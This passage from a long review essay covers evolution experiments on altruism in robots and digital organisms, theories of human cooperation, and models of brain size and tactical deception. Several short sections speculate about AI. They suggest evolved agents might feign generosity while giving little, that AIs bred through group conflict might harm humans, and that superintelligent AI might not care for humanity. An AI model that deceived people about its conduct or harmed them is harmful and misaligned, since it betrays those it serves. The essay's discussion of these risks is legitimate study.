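André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded how often the partner had helped. Ten populations evolved for 2,000 generations. The robots became good foragers, but they rarely helped, and the partner's record did not affect whether they did.

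Yet these networks were capable of reciprocity. André and Nolfi rewarded conditional helping directly and so bred robots that helped only partners with a good record. Once these robots were common enough, they did better than selfish ones. When André and Nolfi added about one reciprocating robot per generation to an evolving population, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

Reciprocity was hard to evolve from selfishness. Even the closest reciprocator that André and Nolfi could breed was 15 mutations away from a selfish robot, whereas in the usual models of tit-for-tat, a single mutation turns a selfish agent into a competent reciprocator. The intermediate robots did badly. Some focused so much on their partners that they neglected to eat, and others drove into their partners and could not separate. Starting with robots that always helped did not work either, because among unrelated partners,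 helping declined before any of it became conditional.

These results show that a strategy can be stable once it exists but still be very hard for selection to reach. They come from one task and one kind of network, and André and Nolfi do not claim that reciprocity can never evolve.

### Restraint when nobody keeps score

In all of these experiments, people decided what earned points. Montanier and Bredeche (2011) used no points in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*. Each of their 100 simulated robots carried a genome that determined its network's weights, and constantly broadcast slightly mutated copies to any robot nearby. At the end of a generation, every robot deleted its genome and picked a new one at random from those it had received. A genome therefore spread if its robot stayed active and met many others, and disappeared if the robot ran out of energy first.

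The robots got their energy from 800 food items. One output of the network determined how much of an item's 50 units the robot took, and the more it took, the longer the item needed to grow back. If every robot took as much as it could, food might become so scarce that the whole population stopped for good. Montanier and Bredeche measured restraint as the energy that a robot had room for but left behind.

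They tried 16 regrowth times, from 25 to 400 time steps for a fully eaten item, and ran each 600 times. When food grew back quickly, the typical robot left almost nothing. When regrowth took about 100 steps or more, restraint evolved and persisted. In further runs, the robots preferred genomes similar to the one they had just deleted, which made the population more closely related. This roughly doubled the restraint, but it also left fewer robots active, and populations died out about as often as before, so the more restrained populations were not better off.

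In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, Montanier and Bredeche (2013) made food steadily scarcer until every population died out. Robots left no food behind while conditions were easy, but left about 5 of the 50 units once food became scarce. In separate runs, the experimenters fixed the amount left behind at either 5 or 40 units. Populations fixed at 5 survived better at first, but when food became even scarcer, those fixed at 40 did better than both those fixed at 5 and those whose restraint could evolve. Selection had not produced the level of restraint that best preserved the population. There was little reason to expect it to, because each population evolved alone and those that survived could not replace those that died out.

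Robots that leave food behind should also stay close to home, where relatives are more likely to eat it. When Montanier and Bredeche replayed the evolved genomes under identical conditions, the more restrained robots covered less ground. In the original runs under harsh conditions, robots that left 40 units had ranged more widely than those that left 5, but scarcity and the number of surviving robots also affect how far a robot travels.

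It is uncertain how much of this restraint was altruism. A robot that stays in one area may come back and eat the regrown food itself. A robot with plenty of stored energy may also lose nothing by leaving food, because only robots that run out of energy are in danger. The experimenters measured how much energy the robots gave up, but nobody counted how many copies they lost as a result.

### Digital organisms that chose whom to help

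Avida is a software platform in which computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) used it in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* to study how precisely selection directs help. Each population lived on a grid of 3,600 cells, and each new program took over the cell of its parent or one of its parent's neighbours. A program could donate 5 units of energy up to 100 times. Each donation gave the recipient 50 units, which let it run faster and reproduce sooner.

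The first programs could only reproduce. Mutation could then insert ready-made donation instructions into their code, along with a dummy instruction that did nothing, for comparison. When programs could donate either to close kin (a parent or offspring) or to a random neighbour, they evolved to donate to kin nearly 100 times each. They executed the instruction for random donation less often than the dummy. This is a little surprising, since neighbours were often relatives and recipients gained ten times what donors lost. Perhaps this is because neighbours also competed for the same cells.

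Relatives do not always carry the same helping instructions, so the researchers offered a more accurate test, an instruction that donated only to neighbours whose code differed by fewer than 15 changes out of 100 instructions. This instruction largely replaced help for kin, with about 90 donations per program compared with fewer than 10.

Helping only those that carry the helping instruction itself should be the most accurate method. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. In Avida, a program qualified for green-beard donations if it carried the instruction and had used it at least once. This method lost to the similarity test, though Clune and colleagues had expected it to win. A program that donated once received as much as one that donated 50 times, so selection favoured giving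 the minimum. When the researchers raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, the programs gave about that many and hardly any more.

Green-beard helping did win when the requirement was 100. It also won when programs donated only to those that gave exactly as many times as they did, so that a mutant that gave less also received from fewer others. Under this rule, donations stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients had little in common except their generosity, differing on average by 53 changes out of 100 instructions, compared with 14 when programs helped kin.

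Help for kin also stayed near the maximum, although no such rule prevented organisms from giving less. In a 2004 Avida study of suicidal altruism, Goings and colleagues described the rise and fall of what they called "kin-cheaters", organisms that exploit help from relatives. Clune and colleagues explain the pattern with a thought experiment. Suppose a mutant gives less than its relatives do. They keep helping it, so its descendants multiply and replace them. The cheats then have only other cheats as close kin, so they receive little help. More distant families that still help one another now reproduce faster, and the cheats die out. A more generous mutant loses out to its less generous relatives at first, and can spread only if they happen to die off before it does.

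Kin selection can favor even suicide. When a single-celled organism undergoes programmed cell death, the whole organism dies. *Suicidal selection* attributes this behavior to the benefit for surviving relatives nearby and concludes that kin selection alone is enough for it to evolve.

### Parents that feed their young

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) built a world that looks more like an ordinary ecosystem. Up to 2,500 agents moved around a grid and ate plants, each worth 20 units of energy. An agent with at least 85 units could reproduce, which used 30 units, and it died if its energy ran out. The newborn appeared beside its parent with a slightly mutated copy of the parent's network, and could not reproduce for its first 100 time steps. The experimenters used no fitness function and never reset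 the world during a run.

Any agent could give 20 units of energy to an agent next to it. The transfer didn't change the total energy, so it could help a family line only if the energy helped the infant more than it would have helped the parent. The researchers varied this difference by making life harder for infants, which got less energy from each plant or often failed when they tried to eat or move. They estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of infants that other agents fed with those of infants that received no food from others. This probably exaggerates the benefit, since an infant that dies quickly has little time to be fed.

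Where the estimated benefit was larger, agents fed others more and directed more of the food to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. But differences in benefit accounted for only about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding, on a logarithmic scale, and 12% of the variation in how selective it was. The amount and selectivity of feeding were much more closely related to each other, with populations that fed more also feeding their own offspring more selectively.

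Parents could direct food to their own offspring because they could see which infants were theirs and were usually near them. When the researchers removed the signal that identified an agent's offspring, the relationship between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they kept the signal but placed newborns at random on the grid, so staying close to relatives mattered more than recognising them.

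Taylor-Davies and colleagues call this feeding altruistic, but whether it is depends on when one counts an agent's offspring. If one counts them at birth, a parent that gives away energy will have fewer, so the infant gains at its expense. But feeding an infant may be the best way for a parent to have more offspring that survive to adulthood. Biologists disagree about whether parental care is altruism; Floreano and colleagues list it as such. Either way, these networks evolved to give up energy for another agent without any score that rewarded them for it.

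### How much did the designers build in?

Most of the designers gave their agents a ready-made way to help. The food-sharing robots had an output for sharing, and because its weights were random, they shared half their food before any selection. Avida's programs received complete donation instructions, and the agents on the grid had an action for feeding. Evolution determined how often they used these and for whom. The stuck robots are better evidence that selection can build helping from simpler parts, because their networks controlled only two wheels. To rescue a partner, a robot had to notice the blue colour, drive over and wait. Selection produced this whole sequence, but only for clones.

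The designers also chose which robots lived together and which competed with each other. The food-sharing robots helped the seven others in their arena but competed for reproduction with all 1,600 in the population, so a group of generous clones could leave more offspring than a group of selfish ones. If each arena had been allowed exactly eight offspring, a robot that shared would have been feeding its only competitors, and sharing could not have spread at any level of relatedness. Montanier and Bredeche controlled relatedness less directly, since it depended on where the robots went and whom they met, but they still set the range over which genomes travelled.

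So these experiments can show which conditions are enough for altruism to evolve, but not that evolving agents generally tend to become altruistic. They are most informative when the outcome was not obvious beforehand, as when green-beard helping was outcompeted in Avida, or when reciprocity did not evolve among robots that would have benefited from it.

The networks were also tiny. Waibel and colleagues see this as a strength, because it shows that kin selection doesn't require sophisticated mental abilities. The same kin-selection calculation should apply to intelligent agents with billions of connections.

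However, intelligence could change who receives help. The food-sharing robots helped everyone in the arena because they could not tell one another apart. More capable agents might pick out relatives or reliable helpers, which would make self-sacrificing help easier to sustain. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that agents with a memory could keep track of their own offspring without a special signal. Agents that learn during their lifetimes might also acquire reciprocity without needing 15 separate mutations.

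Evolved agents might also become better at appearing generous. Avida's programs could not fake this, because the software ran every newborn in a separate test environment to see whether it donated. Agents that had to judge one another by outward behaviour could make mistakes, and selection would then favour any that passed as helpers while giving little.

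## What made humans cooperative, and how much of it was chance?

The evolved robots and programs in the previous section helped close relatives and hardly anyone else. Humans also help friends, colleagues, and strangers they will never see again. Chimpanzees do much less of this, although our lineages split only about six million years ago. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for the difference. The explanations overlap, and most of their advocates accept parts of the others. But each depends on different conditions, and an artificial population might meet only some of them.

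### Children with many carers

A chimpanzee mother carries her infant almost constantly and raises it nearly alone. Human mothers get help from fathers, grandparents and others, who on average provide about half of all childcare after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Biologists call a species a cooperative breeder if group members other than the parents help raise the young. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that this way of raising children made our ancestors emotionally different from other apes.

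According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020), by about two million years ago mothers were having slow-growing, large-brained children at shorter intervals than other apes, and could not have fed them all without help. In this account, infants could no longer count on their mother's undivided attention, so they had to win over other carers too. Those that were good at noticing what adults wanted, and at appealing to them, were more likely to survive. Adults in turn became more responsive to infants that were not their own. This required no new emotion, because close contact with a baby sets off hormonal changes in helpers that resemble those in mothers. Even a few hours of contact between grandparents and infants can produce a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal bonding.

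Hrdy and Burkart admit that their reconstruction is speculative, since nobody can observe early human infants. The best evidence comes from living primates. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Burkart, Allon and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 species, including three groups of kindergarten children. Any member of a group could pull food within reach of the others but got none itself. Species whose mothers received more help with their young gave more food. In one group of lion tamarins, small monkeys that raise their young together, a member gave food to others in nearly 99% of trials in the last regular session. Lion-tailed macaques gave none in the last two sessions.

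Shared care predicted giving better than brain size, social tolerance, cooperative hunting or strong social bonds did. The children's results fell close to the line the researchers had fitted to the other species, so shared care might also explain why humans give without being asked.

For 11 of the 15 species, the researchers had only one group, so one unusually generous family could have made its whole species look generous. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, also doubt that the experiments reflect life in the wild. Wild marmosets and tamarins give food almost exclusively to their own offspring or younger siblings, usually by letting a begging youngster take it.

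Thornton and colleagues are more critical of the claim that shared care also made humans clever. Marmosets and tamarins have small brains for their size, even though their ancestors separated from those of capuchin monkeys more than 20 million years ago. Help with childcare frees up energy, but a mother can use it to have more young instead, as these monkeys do. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, give shared care a more limited role. Larger brains slow a child's development, which would have left mothers with too few children, but help from others allowed them to have the next child sooner. This explains how our ancestors could evolve large brains and still have enough children, but not what advantage large brains gave them.

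### Food that took two

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, with Melis and colleagues, argues in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012) that early humans gained the ability to work together because they came to depend on food that nobody could get alone. They first got this food by driving other animals away from large carcasses, and later by hunting.

They model this as a stag hunt, a game that favors cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does. Suppose a hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, or join a partner in hunting a stag, which is worth 3 to each of them. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If the partner goes for the stag, the hunter does best by going too, so he has no reason to cheat. But he needs some confidence in his partner, because with these numbers the stag is the better choice only if the partner will turn up more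 than one time in three. It therefore helps if the two can agree beforehand.

People who need partners also have a reason to keep them alive. Tomasello and colleagues express this with an inequality that has the same form as Hamilton's rule:

*sB* > *C*

Here *C* is what the helper gives up, *B* is the benefit to the partner, and *s* is the helper's stake in the partner, which takes the place of relatedness. If saving an injured partner would lead to enough successful hunts for the helper to have 1.3 more offspring, the helper gains by giving up 1.2 offspring to save it. The partner only has to keep hunting, as it would anyway, and does not have to return the favour. Because the helper has more offspring over its lifetime, this is mutual benefit rather than evolutionary altruism, even if the helper acts out of affection.

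The evidence comes mostly from experiments with children and chimpanzees. In one, two chimpanzees had to pull on a rope together to bring in a board with food on it. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, one at each end. When it was in a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal tended to take everything, and the other soon stopped pulling. Pairs of three-year-old children managed both versions. Children of that age also shared a reward more equally if they had earned it together than if they had worked side by side or done nothing, whereas working together made no difference to how equally chimpanzees shared.

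These experiments show that children and chimpanzees differ, but not which ancient activity caused the difference. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, in a comment published with the paper, doubts that it was hunting. She argues that a chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey gives up little, because the figs will still be there later. Babies also seek out joint activity years before they can forage, which suggests to her that the trait first helped them as babies, as Hrdy proposes. Tomasello and colleagues reply that a trait useful to adults can begin to develop in childhood. They accept that shared childcare may have made humans warmer towards one another, but doubt that it taught them to plan together, since carrying someone else's baby requires little coordination.

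The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who broadly agrees with them, thinks they understate how hard it is to prevent cheating. Even if a hunt needs everyone, each hunter would rather someone else stood closest to the leopard. Such a hunt also fails if one person makes a mistake, so sensible hunters would bring a few extra people, who could then leave the work to others.

### Choosing partners

One way to deal with hunters who hang back is to stop hunting with them. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that competition for partners produced the human sense of fairness. Someone who offers too little loses partners to more generous rivals, and someone who offers too much gets exploited. The most successful offer is therefore a fair one, in which each partner's share reflects what they put in.

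This requires that people can tell good partners from bad ones and are free to leave. Baumard and colleagues give evidence for both. In one experiment, 122 secondary-school students anonymously divided a sum between themselves and someone else, then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, especially about friends and classmates they disliked. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another. Anthropologists have found that hunter-gatherers move between camps easily. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people often leave after a quarrel without admitting there was one. Among the Chenchu of India, a man with a bad enough reputation may eventually find no group that will accept him.

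But people who spot frauds better than chance can still often be fooled, and not everyone can leave a bad partner. A serf who is tied to the land, for example, has to take what the lord offers. Guala (2013), in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms*, accepts that partner choice explains fairness among small groups of foragers and in modern democracies, but argues that it does not explain the very unequal societies that came between them. Guala proposes instead that norms follow bargaining power, and are fair only where power is roughly equal.

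### Bullies and enemies

Power may have been fairly even among hunter-gatherers because the weaker members of a band joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them, as the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). They would start with mockery and disobedience, and might go on to expel or even kill a persistent bully. Boehm's evidence is that anthropologists have described such behaviour in many foraging societies, on several continents. Over many generations, this treatment of bullies would have favoured people who could control their aggression and greed.

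Tomasello and colleagues concede, about their own use of evidence from recent foragers, that these groups may not live as people did hundreds of thousands of years ago. Confronting a bully is also dangerous, and everyone would prefer someone else to do it, so the explanation assumes that some cooperation already existed. It need not assume much, since chimpanzees already form small alliances against rivals. The explanation accounts for restraint better than generosity, because a person may learn not to take other people's meat without wanting to give away their own.

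The economist Samuel Bowles proposes conflict between groups as an explanation instead. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish towards each other, and hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Altruism and hostility did badly separately but could spread together, because groups with many hostile altruists won wars. Most of the time, the simulated populations either had few altruists and were at peace, or had many altruists and fought often. Bowles later estimated that war had caused around 14% of deaths in the hunter-gatherer societies for which there was evidence.

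Sterelny argues that neither the data nor the theory shows that competition between groups was as fierce as Bowles claims throughout the Pleistocene, the period from about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago in which most human evolution took place. If Bowles is right, the same process made people willing both to die for their group and to kill outsiders for it. Machines bred to be kind in this way might therefore harm humans unless they saw humans as part of their group.

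### Rules that people learn

Genes change too slowly to explain why some societies cooperate on a far larger scale than others, or why many have come to do so within the past few thousand years. In *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (2021), Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna attribute much of this to culture. People copy successful neighbours and the majority, so members of a group come to share norms, and they disapprove of anyone who breaks them. Groups whose norms promote cooperation tend to grow, win conflicts and attract imitators. Genes then adapt to life under norms, for example by making people quicker to learn rules and to feel shame. The strongest evidence is that people from different societies behave very differently in the same economic games.

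Culture is less convincing as an explanation of how human cooperation began. Burkart and van Schaik (2016), in *The cooperative breeding perspective...*, object that it does not explain why our ancestors became so cooperative when no other great ape did. Tomasello and colleagues similarly argue that competition between groups can only determine which norms survive if the groups' members already know how to make and follow norms.

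The most plausible history combines several of these accounts. Shared childcare could have made people more willing to give, and joint foraging could have made them better at coordinating. Partner choice and resistance to bullies would then have limited exploitation, and norms would have extended cooperation to larger groups. The order of these developments and the importance of war remain uncertain.

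### Which conditions would artificial agents share?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add two more conditions in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book warning that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. They think it was probably important that early humans had only a limited ability to deceive each other and to track who was related to whom. If people cannot calculate relatedness, feelings that evolved for relatives have to depend on rough cues such as familiarity, so they extend to other people too.

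The right-hand column is a judgement about agents that evolve in software. "By default" means the condition would usually hold without anyone arranging it.

| Condition in human evolution | What it contributed | In an artificial population |
|---|---|---|
| Young that depend on care for years | A need for helpers | By design, since a new copy usually works at once |
| Mammals' hormones and maternal bonds | A basis for caring about other people's children | Not at all |
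| Food that nobody can get alone | A stake in other people's survival | By design, through the choice of tasks |
| Repeated meetings | Time for help to pay off | By design |
| Freedom to leave a partner | Competition to be fair | By design |
| Behaviour that others see and talk about | Reputation | By design |
| Rough equality of strength | Protection from bullies | By default among identical agents, but it may not last |
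| Limited ability to deceive | Reputations that reflect real conduct | By default in very simple agents, otherwise by design |
| Limited ability to track relatedness | Affection that extends beyond relatives | By design, since programs can compare their code |
| Rival groups | Loyalty, and hostility to outsiders | By design |
| Norms learned from others | Cooperation in large groups | By default if agents start out trained on human writing, otherwise by design |

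Engineers could therefore arrange most of these conditions, and simulations in which language models play hunter-gatherers include several of them. But few would arise without deliberate design, and providing a condition does not guarantee cooperation. André and Nolfi's robots kept the same partner and had a record of its past help, but reciprocity still did not evolve.

The first two rows bear on an argument Brian Tomasik makes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He suggests that AIs, except those copied from human brains, would probably have less empathy than humans, because parenting helped to produce human empathy and AIs do not have parents or children in the same sense. He also expects most AIs to be less sadistic than humans, so he does not assume that less empathy would make them crueller.

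Tomasik makes this argument in a single sentence, but research on primates gives it some support and suggests a change. Chimpanzees are devoted mothers yet rarely give food to others unprompted, so parenting alone does not seem to be enough. The important factor is care for young that are not one's own. Designers could give artificial agents an infancy, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues did. Those agents evolved to feed their young, but nobody has shown that they felt anything for them. An agent can feed its offspring by following a simple rule, and the feeling in mammals may come from the particular way their parental care evolved.

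### Was kindness a likely outcome?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness depended on many such details. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, they discuss why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They suggest that early humans had to predict what allies and rivals would do, and that the easiest way was to imagine being the other person, whose brain was much like their own, and see how they reacted. But their brains didn't fully separate the imagined feelings from their own, so imagining someone's pain hurt a little.

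An AI that learns to predict humans cannot start this way, because it has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain. It has to model something unlike itself, and it can model pain without feeling it. AIs that deal mainly with copies of themselves could use their own responses to predict each other, but this would not help humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that timing mattered. Human ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to work out whom to trust and why, so they evolved feelings instead, and friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. These aliens might feel attached to anyone who shared half of their ancestry, feel less attached to anyone who shared an eighth, and deal with everyone else by explicit agreement. They would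 cooperate well but have no reason to care about outsiders.

Yudkowsky and Soares's last example is the movement against slavery. They argue that it drew on the Christian belief that God made all people, and that this belief spread partly because it led Christians to send missionaries abroad. People might have reached the same moral view another way, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think we can count on it.

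They call their account of empathy a guess and an oversimplification, and human evolution can't be rerun to test it. They don't claim that kindness is unique to humans, but they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures like us. They think kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems. Artificial agents that evolve together fall somewhere in between, because they share the aliens' history of social competition but not necessarily anything else.

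Some evolutionary psychologists give chance a different role. They argue that our ancestors lived in small groups, where a simple tendency to help people worked well because nearly everyone they met was a relative or might return a favour. That tendency persists in cities full of strangers, where it no longer benefits the helper. Tomasello and colleagues say this view is often called the Big Mistake Hypothesis. If it is right, kindness to strangers is partly a leftover that selection has not had time to remove. Programs that go through thousands of generations in a week might lose such a leftover quickly.

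The best evidence against chance is that helping has evolved many times. Hrdy and Burkart report that cooperative breeding arose repeatedly in insects, and that it occurs in about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Cleaner fish remove parasites from larger fish, which leave if bitten. Baumard and colleagues cite evidence that cleaners behave better when another potential client is watching. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes how marmosets sometimes call the young over and wait, holding out food. Their generosity seems to have evolved separately from ours, since most of our closer primate relatives show little of it.

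If Burkart and her colleagues are right, unprompted giving appears whenever selection favours shared care of the young. They report the same link in birds, whose last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Giving would then be a predictable result of shared care, but shared care is uncommon, at least among mammals. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this evidence. The primate experiments tested only whether animals would feed members of their own group, and animals that cooperate within a group may still attack outsiders. Ants are among the most cooperative animals, and many species kill ants from other colonies.

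A second reason to expect convergence comes from the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where the records included a moral judgement. Intelligent agents of any origin would face some of the same problems if they lived together, so they might arrive at some of the same rules.

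This is a good reason to expect social agents to develop rules, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind. All 60 societies were human, so their members had the same kind of brain and much shared history. Two of the seven virtues, bravery and deference to superiors, would also serve a conquering army well. Rules that solve problems of cooperation protect those whose cooperation is useful, but they give a powerful agent no obvious reason to look after someone who can neither help nor harm it. As Guala points out, human norms have often been unfair where power was unequal.

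Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a more modest hope in a 2023 exchange with Soares on the forum LessWrong. He argued that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them, and that AIs might well do the same. Very slight concern could be enough, because a civilisation that controlled the resources of many stars would give up almost nothing by letting humans live. Soares replied that an AI with a faint interest in humans might satisfy it in ways no human would choose, for example by keeping something that merely resembled us. Christiano answered that people care a little about what cows themselves want, not just about how cows look.

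The way people treat cows shows why this hope is reasonable and how little it may promise. Most people would rather that cows did not suffer, and some countries have laws to protect them. But people still kill hundreds of millions of cattle a year, because they like beef more than they mind the killing. Slight concern protects the weak only when the strong give up almost nothing to protect them, and an AI that was still competing with other AIs for computers and electricity might have to give up more than that to protect humans.

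## Does social life select for the ability to read other minds?

An agent that cared about others would still have to work out what they wanted, which takes theory of mind. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, humans and other clever animals became clever largely because they lived in groups, where they had to cooperate, compete and avoid being cheated. If so, artificial agents that evolve together might come to understand one another without anyone designing them to.

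### The evidence from primate brains

Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey developed the hypothesis that social life selects for the ability to read other minds in the 1960s and 1970s, and much of the evidence since then has come from comparing the sizes of primates' brains. In 1992 Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. The proportion of fruit in their diet had no apparent relation to the neocortex's relative size.

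*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017), a larger comparison, gave the opposite result. After accounting for body size and shared ancestry in 144 species, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that several measures of social life did not predict brain size. Fruit may take more intelligence to find because it grows in scattered places and ripens at different times, and it also supplies more energy to run a large brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, an article about the study, DeCasien recalls that two earlier papers linked the largest brains to different mating systems, one to monogamy and the other to groups in which several males and females mate with each other. Both sets of researchers claimed to have confirmed the hypothesis, which is easy to do if nobody has settled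 beforehand which mating system is more complex.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, object that such comparisons usually treat each species as if it had adapted instantly to its present way of life. Using a model in which brains adapt gradually, they found that both diet and social life mattered. Relative to body size, brains tended to become smaller in lineages that turned to eating leaves, and larger in those that moved from mostly solitary lives to groups with several breeding males and females. Contrary to the hypothesis, doubling group size predicted a brain 2.7% smaller over the 73 million years of primate evolution in their data.

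The answer also depends on which measure of brain size researchers use. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that social behaviour was associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Their own analysis suggests that neocortex size predicts group size, so a large neocortex may allow a species to live in large groups.

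Results from other animals are just as mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. But *Why big brains?* links brain size to ecology in carnivores, and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* does the same for the group that includes octopuses.

Brain size is a poor measure of mind-reading. Scientific American's *Children Anticipate What Others Want, But Great Apes Don’t* describes a more direct test, in which young children from different cultures could anticipate which food another person would prefer, while great apes could not. Chimpanzees live in complicated groups with allies and rivals, so social life alone does not seem to produce this skill.

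### Evolving networks that could grow

Simulations can show whether agents with larger brains leave more offspring, and when in the evolution of cooperation they do. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 neural networks that could gain or lose units by mutation. Each network played a repeated game against all the others, and its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its size.

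Each network took its own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round as inputs, and output the probability that it would cooperate in the next. Between the inputs and the output, it could evolve up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory. A network with none of these units repeated its inherited first move for the whole game. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of units, much as biologists measure it by brain size.

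The simulation ran ten times with a prisoner's dilemma and ten times with a snowdrift game, for 50,000 generations each. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Some cooperation therefore persists even if players meet only once. It makes up 23% of moves in this version of the game, compared with none in the prisoner's dilemma.

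McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and network size in each generation, which is the selection term of the Price equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from almost nothing. In the snowdrift game, it was strongest when cooperation was just above 23%.

Intelligence is most useful when a network meets both cooperators and defectors. If everyone defects, a network can defect without any units and so avoid the penalty for having them. If nearly everyone cooperates, a network that always cooperates does well and needs no units either. In a mixed population, a network that remembers how its opponent has behaved can cooperate with cooperators and defect against the rest, so it mostly helps other cooperators. But once such networks had made cooperation common, simple cooperators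 spread, then defectors spread at their expense, and the cycle began again.

Some of the networks used complex strategies. Many forgave one defection but retaliated after two. Others cooperated until the opponent had defected a few times, and then never cooperated again. "False cooperators" cooperated at first and then switched to defection. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which exploits opponents that base their play on a partner's early moves. As strategies became more complex, selection sometimes favoured still larger networks that could beat them. In the snowdrift game, this arms race could start at any level of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mean strategies drove it while cooperation was rare, and reciprocators like tit-for-tat drove it only after cooperation had become common.

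More intelligence did not make these populations more cooperative overall. Populations with larger networks cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma and very slightly more in the snowdrift game. In both games, their cooperation varied more widely and reached higher peaks.

Reciprocity evolved in these networks but not in André and Nolfi's foraging robots. The networks had an easier task, because their single output already meant "cooperate" or "defect". They also did not need theory of mind, since a network can respond to a series of payoffs without representing what its opponent wants or believes. McNally and colleagues measured only how large the networks became.

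McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness could hold back the evolution of intelligence, because close relatives can cooperate unconditionally, as the food-sharing robots did. Similarly, Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, found that less deliberation evolved when agents interacted only with their neighbours on a network. The cooperators in their model help by intuition and deliberate to spot occasions when defecting would benefit them more.

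### Cooperation and deception

If agents help only those that seem cooperative, cheats have a reason to hide what they do. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models three kinds of agent. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but put some effort into hiding this, for example by defecting only when nobody is watching.

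Suppose again that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, and that cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector 20% of the time. In a population of cooperators, each earns 2 points per round. A lone honest defector earns 0.6, so honest defectors do not spread. A deceiver spends 0.3 points per round on deception. If the deception works 80% of the time, cooperators help the deceiver in 84% of rounds, because they also help by mistake in 20% of the rounds when it fails. The deceiver then earns 2.22 points per round, and deceivers spread. If the deception works only half the time, the deceiver earns 1.5 and deceivers die out.

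Deceivers can be so successful that they replace the cooperators, leaving nobody to fool. The effort of deceiving is then wasted, so honest defectors replace the deceivers and cooperation ends.

Deceivers last longer if deception works less well as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to recognise it. Suppose the chance that a deception succeeds equals the share of the population that is not deceiving. With the same costs and benefits, the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers, and honest defectors cannot invade. Everyone earns about 0.94, less than half of what cooperators earned in a population made up only of cooperators. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* similarly argues that animals seldom deceive members of their own species because, when false signals become common, others stop responding to them or get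 better at detecting them.

McNally and Jackson looked for the predicted link in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded cases of tactical deception, after allowing for the size of the neocortex and for how much researchers had studied them. But the records are mostly anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge, and observers who think a species is cunning may be quicker to interpret its behaviour as deception.

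### "I expect you to expect"

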